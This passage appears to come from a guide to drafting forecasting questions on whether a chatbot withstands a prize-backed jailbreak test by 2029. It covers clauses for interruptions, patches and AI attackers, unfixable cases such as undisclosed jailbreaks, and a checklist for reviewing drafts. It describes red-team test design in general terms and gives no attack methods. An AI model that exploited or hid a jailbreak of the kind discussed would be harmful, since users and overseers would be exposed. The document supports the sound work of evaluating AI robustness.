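| Interruption | "If a government order or a technical failure takes the chatbot offline, the clock stops for up to 60 days." |
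| Closure of the organiser | "A reserve organiser, named before the test, takes over within those 60 days. If nobody can finish the test and the judges have confirmed no break, the platform annuls B." |
| Patches | "A break counts if the attack worked when the team reported it. The organiser records every exchange, and the judges may rely on the recording if the system has changed." |
| AI attackers | "Only hours worked by people count towards the 2,000. AI systems' work counts towards the limits on requests and money. A break counts whether a person or an AI system devised it." |

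The new start date leaves room for the pause, since a test that begins on July 31, 2029 and pauses for the full 60 days ends on December 28. The headlines of A and B must also refer to beginning a test instead of completing one, and A can close on July 30.

The writer should record these changes before forecasting starts. An older Metaculus *Question Template* includes a change log with a date, a username and a summary. The writer can add a version number, like those in Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines*, so that a forecaster who read the first version can see that the restart clause no longer cancels a break.

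### Cases that no wording repairs

No clause can make anyone spend up to $900,000 on a test. If nobody does, the answer to question A will show that, and the panel will have to judge question C on evidence it may find too weak to support either confident answer.

An attacker who finds a break may also keep it secret. A criminal group or an intelligence agency could gain far more from an undisclosed jailbreak of a popular chatbot than from a $100,000 prize. B and C could then both resolve Yes while somebody was using the break. A larger prize would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

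The forecasts may affect the result, a problem Metaculus warns about. If forecasters give a chatbot a 95% chance of passing, skilled teams may decide that the prize isn't worth pursuing, which makes a pass more likely. Hiding the forecasts until the test begins would prevent this, but nobody could use them in the meantime.

Question C relies on the chatbot's December 2029 version. If the developer has retired it by February, outsiders can't check whether a new attack would have worked. The test contract covers only the chatbot that was tested, and the panel may be considering a different one.

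By 2029 anyone may also be able to download an equally capable model without safeguards. The organiser might then be unable to find 40 harmful requests that other tools can't answer, so no qualifying test could begin. The writer could drop the comparison with other tools, but the questions would then count breaks that don't help an attacker. People could disagree about whether such breaks make a chatbot less robust, depending on why they care about robustness, and each side could write a clear question.

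### A checklist for judging a draft

| Check | Send the draft back if |
|---|---|
| Headline | It claims more or less than the criteria |
| Break | Two careful judges could disagree about the same reply, or the draft doesn't state how often an attack must work |
| Comparison | Help that other tools already give counts as a break, or the list of tools has no date |
| System | The product, version, settings or rule on repairs is missing |
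| Usefulness | A chatbot that refuses everything would pass |
| Attacker | Any limit on knowledge, access, hours, requests, money, skill or AI assistance is missing |
| Detection power | Nobody could estimate the test's chance of finding a break |
| Incentive | A skilled attacker would do better to stay away or keep the break secret |
| Silence | The system counts as robust because nobody attacked it or nobody published |
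| No test | The draft has no rule for a test that never begins |
| Escape | The developer can avoid a bad answer by patching, withdrawing or repeating the test |
| Dates | The same deadline covers the attack and the proof of it |
| Resolver | The resolver has a stake in the answer, can't see the evidence or has no replacement |
| Annulment | The grounds aren't listed, or one side can bring them about |
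| Harm | A forecaster could profit by paying for a crime, or the text helps an attacker |
| Interpretation | A reader can't separate the chance of a test from the chance of passing it |
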